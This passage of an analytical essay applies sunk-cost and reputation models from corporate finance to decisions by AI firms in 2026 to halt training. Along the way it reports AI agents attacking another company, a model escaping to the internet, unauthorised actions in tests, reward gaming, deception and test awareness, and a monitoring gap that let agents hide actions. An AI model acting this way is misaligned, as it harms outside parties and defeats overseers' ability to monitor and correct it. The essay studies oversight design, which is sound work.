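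Guenzel matched 279 US acquisitions since 1980 that the buyer later sold completely with 279 similar ones that the buyer did not sell. The median price was $99 million. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the chance change in cost, a difference of 1.28% of the buyer's market value, lowered the rate of later sales by 8% to 9%, for example from 10 in every 100 businesses a year to just over 9. By comparison, distress in the acquired business's industry raised the rate by almost half.

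In his model, a manager affected by sunk costs feels a loss of κ when selling a business for every dollar the firm paid for it. A manager with κ = 0 sells as soon as the business is worth less to the firm than to a buyer. With κ = 0.1, the manager waits until the business is worth 10 less to the firm than to a buyer if the firm paid 100, and 11 less if bad luck raised the price to 110.

A rising market might affect later sales other than through the price paid, for instance by signalling a boom. Guenzel therefore compared deals made in the same year, and also tested market movements in the three months after completion, when the price could no longer change. Those movements had no detectable effect, and the estimate is precise enough to make an effect as large as the main one unlikely. A second test, on 91 deals whose price was fixed in dollars, also found no detectable effect, but that is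 too few deals to rule out one of the same size.

Few buyers withdrew from deals that market rises had made more expensive, and the result hardly changed when Guenzel removed the deals most likely to collapse. It is therefore unlikely that the result arose because buyers with doubts withdrew, leaving the most enthusiastic buyers, who would later sell less anyway.

### Does the effect leave with the chief executive?

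If executives' personal motives explain why a higher acquisition cost makes a sale less likely, the effect should weaken when the chief executive who made the acquisition leaves. Guenzel tested this using only businesses that firms eventually sold. For 57% of the firms, the chief executive changed between the purchase and the sale. The same increase in cost lowered the rate of sale by 13% while the acquiring chief executive was in office and by 7% afterwards.

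He describes the effect as concentrated in the first period, but the evidence for a difference between periods is weaker than that suggests. Both estimates are imprecise, and if they are treated as independent, the gap between them is less than one standard error of the difference, so it could easily arise by chance. The effect may also partly persist after the chief executive changes, perhaps because directors and other managers who approved the deal are still there.

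Even when chance had not changed the cost, the rate of sale was about 78% higher under a new chief executive, a much larger difference than a lucky or unlucky price made. Sunk costs may still explain much of the old chief executives' reluctance to sell, because luck changed only a small part of the price and the rest was sunk too. But the 78% also reflects differences in strategy, information, reputation and private benefits, and nobody knows how much of it each factor explains.

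### Why luck is a problem for reputation models

Chief executives don't control the stock market, so one who paid $110 million for an acquisition because the market rose is no worse at choosing acquisitions than one who paid $100 million because it didn't. Anyone who looks up the dates can see that the extra $10 million came from the market's rise.

In Kanodia and colleagues' model, a manager compares J, the gain from switching, with F, the future wages lost by being seen to switch. The part of the price due to luck affects neither. If J was 28 and F was 31 before the market rose, they are still 28 and 31 afterwards, so the manager should be exactly as reluctant to sell. Private benefits don't change either, since paying more for an acquisition doesn't make a larger empire more enjoyable to run. These explanations may all hold for other decisions, or may account for most of the reluctance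 to sell acquisitions, but they can't by themselves explain Guenzel's result.

A defender of the reputation account could reply that real observers are less careful than the ones in the models. If the firm sells the business for $80 million, newspapers will report a loss of $30 million instead of $20 million, and few readers will remember what the market did years before. Even a calm chief executive would then have a reason to delay the sale. Guenzel raises a version of this reply, in which board members fall for the sunk cost fallacy and chief executives who care about their careers go along with them.

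He looked for it by comparing chief executives of different ages, since younger ones have longer careers ahead and, usually, less settled reputations. If career concerns were the cause, the effect should be larger for younger executives, but it was about 7% for the youngest quarter and 14% for the rest. The test therefore doesn't support the reply. It doesn't rule it out either, because the figure for younger executives is imprecise and older ones may care just as much about how people will remember them.

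The buyers here spent no extra cash, and the effect was larger for firms with easy access to finance (about 13%) than for firms without it (about 6%). Both facts count against another objection, that expensive acquisitions leave a firm short of money. McAfee and colleagues argued that people in that position are often right to stick with what they have.

Guenzel found that sale prices did not cluster around purchase prices. This is evidence against another explanation, that sellers use the purchase price as a starting point for negotiations and hold out for it. The effect seemed larger at smaller companies, whose chief executives he takes to be less sophisticated on average. The estimates fell from 16% for the smallest quarter of firms to 8% for the largest, though each is uncertain.

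If luck changes the decision, at least one group is departing from the first best, but the result can't show whether the unlucky buyers kept their businesses too long or the lucky buyers sold too soon. Guenzel offers some evidence that the unlucky buyers waited too long. He estimated when they would have sold if the price had not risen, and found that between that date and the actual sale, their shares did 3.9% worse than their industry on average. He acknowledges that the poor performance might have caused the sale instead of resulting from the delay.

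### Delays that outsiders may misread

A second study of luck gives more support to the reputation explanation. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, examined more than 10,000 clinical trial projects begun by US companies between 1985 and 2019. Firms must state in advance when they expect a trial to end, so the researchers could measure each trial's delay, which averaged almost a year. All the trials in the sample had met their targets, but firms later dropped 31% of the projects. A delay one standard deviation longer lowered that share by about 4 percentage points.

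A delay normally looks like a reason to stop a project, or at least no reason to continue. Delayed drugs were not better by any measure of quality that Guenzel and Liu could find, and firms had not used the extra time to experiment more with doses. To isolate delays that the firm didn't cause, they used crowding at trial sites. When a hospital takes on more trials, it can run short of patients, staff and equipment, which slows all of its trials. Delays caused by crowding had a similar effect.

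The effect was stronger for chief executives whose wealth depended more on the share price, and twice as strong when the same person was in charge at the start and end of the trial phase. The finding about staying in charge is consistent with both self-justification and concern for reputation. The link with the share price is more informative, because if private benefits were the cause, executives with more of their own wealth at stake should stop bad projects sooner. Guenzel and Liu suggest instead that these executives fear investors will see the end of a delayed project as bad news about the firm or its chief executive.

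Luck can affect a manager's reputation because outsiders see that a trial is late but may not know that the hospital was crowded. Suppose 30 of 100 able managers and 60 of 100 weak ones have a late trial. A manager whose trial is late then has a reputation of 30/90, or 0.33, even if crowding caused the delay. An able manager who stops then takes the damaged reputation to the next job, while one who continues may recover some of it by finishing the next phase on time. In Guenzel and Liu's model, the delay has no effect if outsiders can see ability directly.

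The average firm had 136 drug projects, so small firms with nothing else to work on can't explain this result. Continuing the delayed projects led firms to start fewer new ones, particularly for other diseases. But it did not clearly leave patients worse off. Drugs that reached the market because of a delay had only slightly more reported side effects, a difference that could be due to chance, and delays made firms more likely to bring out drugs for diseases that lacked treatments.

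### What would separate the remaining explanations

The two studies of luck had different results, perhaps because outsiders can check stock market movements more easily than crowding in hospitals. An experiment could test this by having managers decide whether to sell a business that had ended up costing more because of luck. Some would report to a board that saw only the final price, and others to a board that also saw exactly how much of it was due to luck. If the extra cost influenced only the first group, those managers would have been worrying that the board would blame them for bad luck. An effect in the second group as well would mean that managers make the mistake themselves, even when the board can see the role of luck.

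Even that experiment would miss managers who have internalised how others judge them, a possibility that Dorison and colleagues raised. Such managers would be equally reluctant to sell no matter which board they faced.

Option value is hard to rule out for a different reason. The field studies compare groups, and none of them records the manager's own estimate of the project's chances at the time of the decision. They can show that cash, luck or a new chief executive changed how long firms persisted, but not which projects were escalation errors. To identify those, researchers would need forecasts that managers wrote down before deciding, and some assurance that the managers had no reason to distort them.

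## Who knows and who decides when an AI firm considers a halt

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, suspended parts of their training after safety incidents. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release. These decisions closely resemble the choice about the last 40 in the running example. Insiders know more than the board, the firm has already spent a great deal, and the leaders' careers and the value of their shares depend on the project. Whether the economic models apply depends on who sees the evidence, who can act on it, and how a halt affects the people who order it.

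### Who can stop a model

Staff make the quickest decisions at OpenAI. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated monitor pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

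More senior people decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it. A model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

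Fama and Jensen's separation between proposing and approving decisions is weak at OpenAI below the board, because the leaders who approve a halt also run the projects. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. But it said only that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to present material changes to the framework to the committee, but has no such requirement for decisions to halt or resume a training run.

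Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgement about safeguards and then informed the board. Google DeepMind's framework that year required approval by a corporate governance body but did not name it. Formal rules like these cover only the most senior decision-makers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed training environments (the sets of tasks on which a model practises) that automated monitors had flagged. Flawed environments therefore stayed in use longer than they should have, and senior staff may never have been asked to consider a halt.

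### What stopped and what carried on

Most of the halts concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

| Halt | What the firm learned | When the public heard of the halt | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | On 20 July, that its AI agents had probably attacked another company; on 7 August, that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking | 7 and 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
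| Anthropic, August | By 4 August, that its models had taken unauthorised actions on real systems during tests | 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks; outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, September | On 20 September, that a model in training had reached the internet | Within a week | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Security tests by AI agents |
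| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | From internal tests, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor | 28 September | The release planned for October | Reportedly, further training of the underlying model |

In the first case, Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out who had probably carried it out. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

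OpenAI then halted in stages. It stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, opened a restricted route for running code fairly soon afterwards, and decided workload by workload what else could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a further step, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI told officials about some of this before it had to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra, the new model. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the largest run had restarted four days earlier and that it now considered Astra safe enough to release.

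By September OpenAI was finding out much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The public learned of the halt within days, but OpenAI waited until 23 October to say that training had resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A firm that wanted credit for halting might well announce the halt quickly but delay announcing the restart. The delay also has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI had found flaws in widely used software during the pause and its maintainers needed time to fix them.

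None of the four halts ended a project for good. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both firms were slowing some work but neither was stopping. Two things they gave up were fairly small losses. OpenAI deactivated an internal research prototype involved in the July attack, but it had never meant to release that prototype, according to OpenAI (2026). In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after the model began gaming its rewards.

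The February case also shows how suspending a training run differs from suspending a half-built plant. Anthropic went back to a saved copy of the model from before the bad behaviour appeared, changed the environments and carried on training. The main drawbacks of a pause are idle computers, delay and ground lost to rivals, but the firm may learn something from it. When Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10% of those in use. In option-value terms, a short pause that finds that many problems can easily be worthwhile for the firm, even if any benefits to others are ignored.

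The 2026 cases are evidence about pauses, but they provide little evidence about whether either firm would abandon a model it had expected to make a lot of money.

### Is the evidence private?

In the models of late discovery and hidden failures, a manager has seen bad news that outsiders have not. Much of the evidence in AI firms is also hard for outsiders to see. Since July, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which many of them had presumably not noticed. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that assess AI risks, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two nonprofits that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

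Outsiders given access to an AI firm still see only part of the evidence. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The same article describes a deal that gives METR staff access to Anthropic's systems much like an employee's, though Anthropic's employees are not supposed to share details of how its models are built. Four outside assessors began work at OpenAI in November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that one of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

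Employees can also pass information to outsiders, at some risk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that it was punishing them for raising concerns. The three dispute this, saying that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and that they had been warning colleagues about designs that could make models harder to understand. Whichever account is right, other employees now have more reason to hesitate before talking to an outside researcher.

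But an AI firm can't always hide a failure indefinitely, the way managers can in Halac and Kremer's model. It can hide a poor test result, but not a failure that affects someone else's computers. Hugging Face knew about the July attack first, and the UK government's AI Security Institute itself reported the incident in its testing of an Anthropic model.

The July attack also fits neither "private" nor "public" very well. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but apparently nobody there had understood them until 20 July. In the economic models, the manager sees the news and then decides how to respond. When the news is in the logs of many automated agents, the firm can have the evidence without anyone knowing what it contains.

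A leader whose reputation would suffer from a halt also has a reason not to look very hard for bad news that would require one. Looking also takes substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the activity it watches and, to its credit, now runs it anyway. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

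### When the tests stay quiet

Safety testing looks like bad-news learning. It is bad news when a model cheats or breaks out, and each clean test adds some reassurance. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it decided to release Astra. In tests modelled on the July incident, an earlier model tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

A clean test result is more reassuring when the test catches a larger share of flawed models. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of having no serious flaw, and that models without one always pass. If the tests catch 90% of flawed models, a clean result raises that chance to 0.98. If they catch only 20%, it rises only to 0.83.

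Events in 2026 suggest that firms don't know which of these cases they are in. In July, limited use by employees exposed failures in a long-running model that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company paused access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as that in its own incidents. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. One reason it gave was evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better under observation, tests can find no failures even when it is unsafe.

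Two other features of Halac and Kremer's model fit AI training poorly. Their project is permanently good or bad, but training changes an AI system every week, so last month's clean record partly describes an earlier version. In their model, a single failure also proves that the project is bad, while AI firms treat most failures as faults to repair. OpenAI's training halts ended with new safeguards and a restart, so they probably damaged its reputation less than admitting that a project had failed would have.

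### What a halt does for a reputation

If halting an AI model hurts a leader's reputation the way switching projects hurts a manager's in Kanodia and colleagues' analysis, firms will halt too rarely. But a halt can also earn praise, because it shows that a firm takes safety seriously enough to lose money over it. Both effects can follow from the same assumptions.

Suppose there are 100 careful firms and 100 careless ones, and outsiders are trying to tell which are which. Ten of the careful firms and 40 of the careless ones run into a serious safety problem. Eight of those ten careful firms halt, but only 12 of the 40 careless ones do. Eight of the 20 firms that halt are therefore careful, so a firm that halts has a reputation of 0.4, meaning that outsiders see a 40% chance that it is careful.

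If outsiders already know about the problem, the firm's reputation is 10/50, or 0.2, before it decides. Halting raises it to 0.4, and carrying on lowers it to 2/30, or 0.07. If the problem is secret, a firm that carries on looks like every other firm that has not halted, and its reputation is 92/180, or 0.51. Halting lowers it to 0.4. A firm that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to halt after a public incident but a reason to carry on after a private finding.

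The August halts belong to the first group. Both followed incidents that were already public, yet some of the coverage was critical. Axios wrote that OpenAI had "blinked first". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days earlier Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. A rival had thus presented the need for a pause as a sign of weaker safeguards, which is similar to how employers in the model of late discovery interpret a switch.

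On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training. It had suspended higher-risk environments for several weeks, probably including the weeks when it was explaining why it didn't need a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the company's explanation that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading AI lab to reveal a pause. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because suspending some environments is not the same as pausing its most capable models, but anyone comparing the two firms in mid-August would have been misled.

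OpenAI's two later halts are harder for the reputation account to explain, because they followed findings that the company could perhaps have kept to itself. The clearer example is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes it as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model had fallen short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done.

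This is some evidence that leaders now gain by halting. OpenAI cited both its training pauses and the shelved model in November as proof of its standards, which it would not have done if it thought they were embarrassing. The leaders of both firms had by then called publicly for slower development, so going ahead with a model that failed the company's own tests would have looked hypocritical. However, OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so when it shelved the successor it gave up an improvement but kept its main product. And if a firm can win praise with an eleven-day pause, it has no obvious reason to extend the pause to a year.

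The public evidence also has a selection problem. Outsiders see the halts that firms announce and the problems that become public, but they cannot count the times a firm carried on after a private finding, and the reputation models describe those cases.

The models would also need adjusting to fit the people at the top. In Kanodia and colleagues' model, the manager worries about the next employer. Founders and chief executives of AI firms are more likely to worry about investors, recruits, customers and regulators, who may want different things. For example, a halt can reassure regulators but alarm investors. A team leader whose training run is halted is closer to the manager in the model, but none of the public accounts covers what happened to such people.

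### A project that succeeds and still does harm

A dangerous AI model differs from the failing projects it has been compared to so far, which fail because they are unprofitable. A model can work and sell well yet be dangerous, so the same news can be good for the firm and bad for everyone else. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known security flaws into working attacks. That kind of skill made it more valuable to companies defending their systems, but it was also why OpenAI delayed it.

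Suppose continuing a project is worth 8 to the firm, after allowing for every option to stop later, but carries a 1% chance of 2,000 in damage to people outside the firm. Including them, it is worth

8 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −12

The firm's option value of 8 is correct for the firm, but it leaves out the 20 of expected harm to others. As in the Panalba exercise, continuing is not an escalation error by the owners' standard. If the board counts only the 8, giving it better information does not help the people who might be harmed.

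OpenAI's written rules cover more than the company's own gain of 8. Under its governance framework, the company will not release a model whose remaining risks are above an acceptable level. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If the example is in millions of dollars, damage of 2,000 clearly qualifies. A 2% chance of damage worth 900 would make continuing nearly as bad, at 8 − 18 = −10, but might fall outside the definition. The committee that oversees these decisions also belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and the company's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A board that took the mission literally would include the expected damage, value continuing at −12, and regard it as an error.

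### What shares and rivals add

Giving managers shares helped counter private benefits, but here it strengthens the incentive to continue. A leader with 2% of the firm gains 0.16 from continuing and one with 20% gains 1.6, while the expected harm of 20 falls on other people in both cases.

Legal liability would change this if the firm had to pay for enough of the damage. If it had to pay 40%, its expected bill would be 8 and it would gain nothing by continuing. But a firm worth only 500 can't pay more than a quarter of a 2,000 loss, so its expected bill is at most 5 and it still gains at least 3 by continuing. Indebted owners gambled with their lenders' money in the same way, although those lenders had agreed to lend.

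The most respectable argument against halting is that a developer who pauses alone may achieve little if its rivals keep going. Anthropic gave this reason in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

In the example, if the firm halts and a rival's model causes part of the same damage anyway, the halt prevents less than 20 of expected harm. Halting is still worth the 8 the firm gives up if it prevents more than 40% of the damage, so continuing is better overall only if rivals would cause more than 60% of it anyway. This calculation favors continuing, because it counts the firm's whole 8 as an overall gain, when part of it may be business taken from those rivals.

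So the February argument depends on a number that nobody knows and that the firm has every reason to overestimate. The argument is stronger when a firm withholds a model that is good at hacking, because criminals may soon be able to use a rival's. It is much weaker when a firm's own agents are escaping from its own training environments, because stopping them is still beneficial if a rival carries on. Most of the halts in 2026 were of this second kind.

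Anthropic still paused later in the year after dropping the pledge, but it no longer had a commitment that would have applied when pausing was most expensive. Like the bank that can't credibly refuse a second loan, a firm without such a commitment will decide whether to pause when the model is nearly finished and competitors are close behind. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said that this was not a response to any safety incident.

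In a related complaint, OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs held themselves to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It wants shared standards so that more cautious firms don't fall behind. As a step towards a common measure, it published figures on its models' progress, but these come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot check them.

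## What the models imply for designing halt decisions

Each model of persistence has implications for who should be able to halt a project, when, and on what evidence. AI firms adopted several halt designs of this kind in 2026, mostly in response to their own accidents. None has been in place long enough to show whether it improves decisions, so the case for each still rests largely on theory and on whether the theory's assumptions hold inside an AI firm.

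### Who can halt, and by when

If a project's team wants it to run too long, Grenadier and colleagues' model implies that the board should keep the power to stop it, follow the team's advice to stop, and stop it on a fixed date if the team hasn't advised stopping by then. In the example where the manager wanted a delay of ten weeks, this rule reduced the board's expected loss from 0.040 to 0.029. The drawback is that half the projects the board stops at the deadline should have run a little longer.

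The board has to know that the team leans towards continuing. It can probably assume this of people whose own training run is at stake, but not of a safety team that would rather stop too soon, and it would discount that team's warnings. But in Orlov and colleagues' model, someone who wants to stop early and can run tests that everyone can check will reveal everything immediately. A firm could therefore let its most cautious staff run the tests and leave the decision to the board. This inference combines two separate models, neither of which includes both kinds of staff.

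The default when nobody speaks matters a great deal. In Grenadier and colleagues' model, the project stops at the deadline. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, also described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, has the same default.

Half an hour is too short to decide whether a whole training run is safe. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that OpenAI proposed in September that senior leaders make that decision by reviewing each run, and that any one of them could veto the run. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

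Suppose each of three reviewers would veto 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, they let through 6% of unsafe runs and block 27% of safe ones. If they all rely on the same briefing and always agree, they let through 40% of unsafe runs and block 10% of safe ones. Two of the three posts at OpenAI are in research, so the real figures are probably in between.

### When the board leans the same way

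Keeping the decision above the team helps only if the board wants to stop at the right time. In the deadline example, suppose the manager wants a delay of 0.2 and the board wants one of 0.1. The board will then set its deadline at 1.0, the end of the year, instead of 0.8, and the expected loss, still measured from the right date, rises from 0.029 to 0.035. A board half as biased as the manager therefore loses half the benefit of the deadline, and a board that also wants a delay of 0.2 never overrules the manager.

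A board can also judge the owners' interests perfectly and still be biased from the public's point of view. In the earlier example of a dangerous AI model, if the directors count only the firm's gain of 8 and not the expected harm to other people, no deadline or test will make them stop.

The White House accord of September 2026 gives boards a formal role. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee receives reports from both the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and is responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems.

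The second source of reports is valuable because the directors no longer depend entirely on what managers choose to pass on. But more information doesn't change what the directors want, and a duty to see that a problem is fixed is weaker than a duty to halt the project until it is. Directors who are independent of management may still put shareholders first. To satisfy the model's premise, the committee would also need to be instructed to count harm to outsiders, and its members' pay probably couldn't depend on the share price. The drawback is that directors with nothing to gain from a project may be too quick to stop good ones.

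In Gieczewski and Kosterina's model, even a balanced organisation can become less willing to halt a project, because failures drive out the most cautious members and those who remain carry on. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that two AI researchers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, resigned within about a month in the autumn of 2026 over the risks of AI. This fits the model's account of cautious members leaving, but two resignations can't show that either firm became less willing to halt.

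### Who chooses the tests

A manager who designs the test can leave the board no better off than if it had learned nothing. In the running example, where the project has a 0.3 chance of being good, suppose all good projects pass a test and a share q of bad ones also pass. The test is then worth

0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × q × 40 = 18 − 28q

to the board. The manager's own design lets through 64% of bad projects and is worth nothing. An outsider whose test lets through 30% is far from perfect, but the test is worth 9.6. If it also fails one good project in ten, it is still worth 7.8. A rather clumsy independent test can therefore be much better than an expert one designed by the team.

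The same is true of timing. In the earlier example, a company that chose the date of a conclusive test left the public with none of the test's value of 6. A regulator that fixed the date at one quarter would preserve 4 of the 6.

The outsider has to know enough to design a useful test without the team's guidance, and the board has to understand the result. Interested parties often help choose the evidence in other industries too. Orlov and colleagues note that FDA guidance lets a manufacturer suggest ways of monitoring its product before the agency issues a recall. They also cite the maker of the Taser stun gun, which persuaded police departments with tests that were only partly informative.

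An evaluator who works inside an AI firm can, in principle, choose what to look at. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* also reports that METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses during their pilot review, which suggests that such access can work. One review is not much evidence, but it did at least take place at an AI firm.

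However, OpenAI grants this access and could withdraw it. The promise appears in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. Four outside assessors started work at OpenAI the following month, so the worst of these fears had not come true by then.

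The accord's auditing arrangements are further from the design the model implies. Business Standard reports that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, and that the companies will meet to agree on standards. Each company can presumably choose its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes for more work has some reason to prefer tests the client will pass.

A company can't cancel an audit as easily when the law requires it, as Illinois law will from 2028. But how much these audits help with halt decisions will depend on who picks the auditor, who sets the date and what must happen after a bad finding. A training run may also end before a scheduled audit begins.

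Fixing tests in advance can also lead an evaluator to miss problems that nobody foresaw. An evaluator limited to last year's tests would have missed the failures that OpenAI discovered only when employees began using its long-running model. The firm should decide beforehand who will choose the tests and when the results are due, but leave the evaluator free to add tests later.

### When silence stops being reassuring

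In Halac and Kremer's bad-news example, for about the first ten months managers stop a project at its first failure, and after that they hide failures. A board that inspects every project at six months will find nothing, because the managers with failures have already stopped. A board that inspects a year after the hiding begins will find hidden failures in about 10% of the projects still running. Stopping each one saves 1.05, so the late inspection is worth up to 0.11 per project. A board that can inspect only once should do so late, even though a long clean record makes inspection look least necessary then.

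The prediction that staff will start hiding failures after a certain date assumes that only the team sees failures and that a halt amounts to a confession. Neither is always true at an AI firm, and no board could work out that date for its own staff. The more modest practical lesson is that a board should not accept weaker evidence just because there has been a long quiet period. The main drawback is that monitoring has to continue.

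Publishing the results can undo some of the benefit. Halac and Kremer found that a rough public rating before a project starts can lead managers to hide failures sooner. The same reasoning applies to a late inspection. Just before the inspection, outsiders give each project a 0.875 chance of being good, and a manager with a new failure is indifferent between hiding it and stopping. If the inspection publicly clears the project, that chance rises to 0.98, and a manager whose project fails the following week gains about 0.12 a year by saying nothing.

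This argument weighs against relying on a single published certificate, but much less against using evaluators who stay on. If the evaluators can see failures as they happen, the manager can't hide them. If the evaluators can't see them, the board could repeat the inspections on dates the team doesn't know, or hear the results before the public does. The rough rating also did little harm in the original example.

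### Warnings from staff

In Levitt and Snyder's model, paying a manager for early warnings is expensive because a manager who never tried to make the project succeed can collect the payment too. This is less of a problem when the firm pays for warnings from an engineer whose effort has little effect on the outcome.

Suppose an engineer has seen the disappointing test and thinks reporting it carries a 5% chance of dismissal, which would cost the engineer 20. A reward of just over 1 then makes reporting worthwhile, and the firm saves 10 by stopping. If the engineer thinks the chance is 20%, the reward has to exceed 4. The firm could instead protect people who report problems, which lowers their risk and therefore the reward it needs to pay.

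The dismissals at OpenAI may have raised that estimate. Mediafax reports that the company accuses the dismissed employees of, among other things, sharing information with an outside review group without following the proper procedures. Korbak and colleagues reply that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation into the July attack, and that its staff now have to guess what is allowed.

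The letter asks for clear rules about what staff may share with evaluators. Such rules would make speaking up less risky and have few drawbacks.

Laws that protect whistleblowers also reduce what employees can expect to lose by speaking up. They help only if the employee knows something useful and can prove retaliation, and they do little to stop a future employer from quietly choosing someone else. They also protect people who are mistaken or have a grudge. Even a protected warning achieves little if it never reaches anyone with the power to halt the project.

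OpenAI's September guidelines take a different and possibly cheaper approach. Before leaders review the safety argument for a training run, another team member has to write a report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Because criticising the argument is that person's job, doing so reveals nothing about their loyalty. The critic still needs the skill to find the flaws and a job that doesn't depend on the leaders whose run is under review.

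The guidelines also make a run's senior leader directly responsible for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and include safety in performance reviews. Levitt and Snyder's result that an early warning should earn more than an unannounced failure suggests caution about these reviews. If reviewers judge a problem the leader reported as harshly as one the leader hid, the leader has another reason to keep quiet.

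### What a request to continue should contain

The option models imply that a team asking to continue should state what it will test, what the test will cost and which result would end the project. For the project with a 0.3 chance of success, the plan to spend 10 on a decisive test was worth 8 if the firm would stop after a bad result and −20 if it would finish anyway. Unless the team names that result in advance, the board can't easily tell which of these two plans it is approving.

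OpenAI came fairly close to this in August. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it said it was holding back its largest run while it used smaller ones to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards. This put a cheap test before an expensive step, but the statement didn't name a result that would have led OpenAI to abandon the large run.

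Safety cases could make such requests routine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation, and ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Stopping would then become the default, since a team would need convincing documentation to continue.

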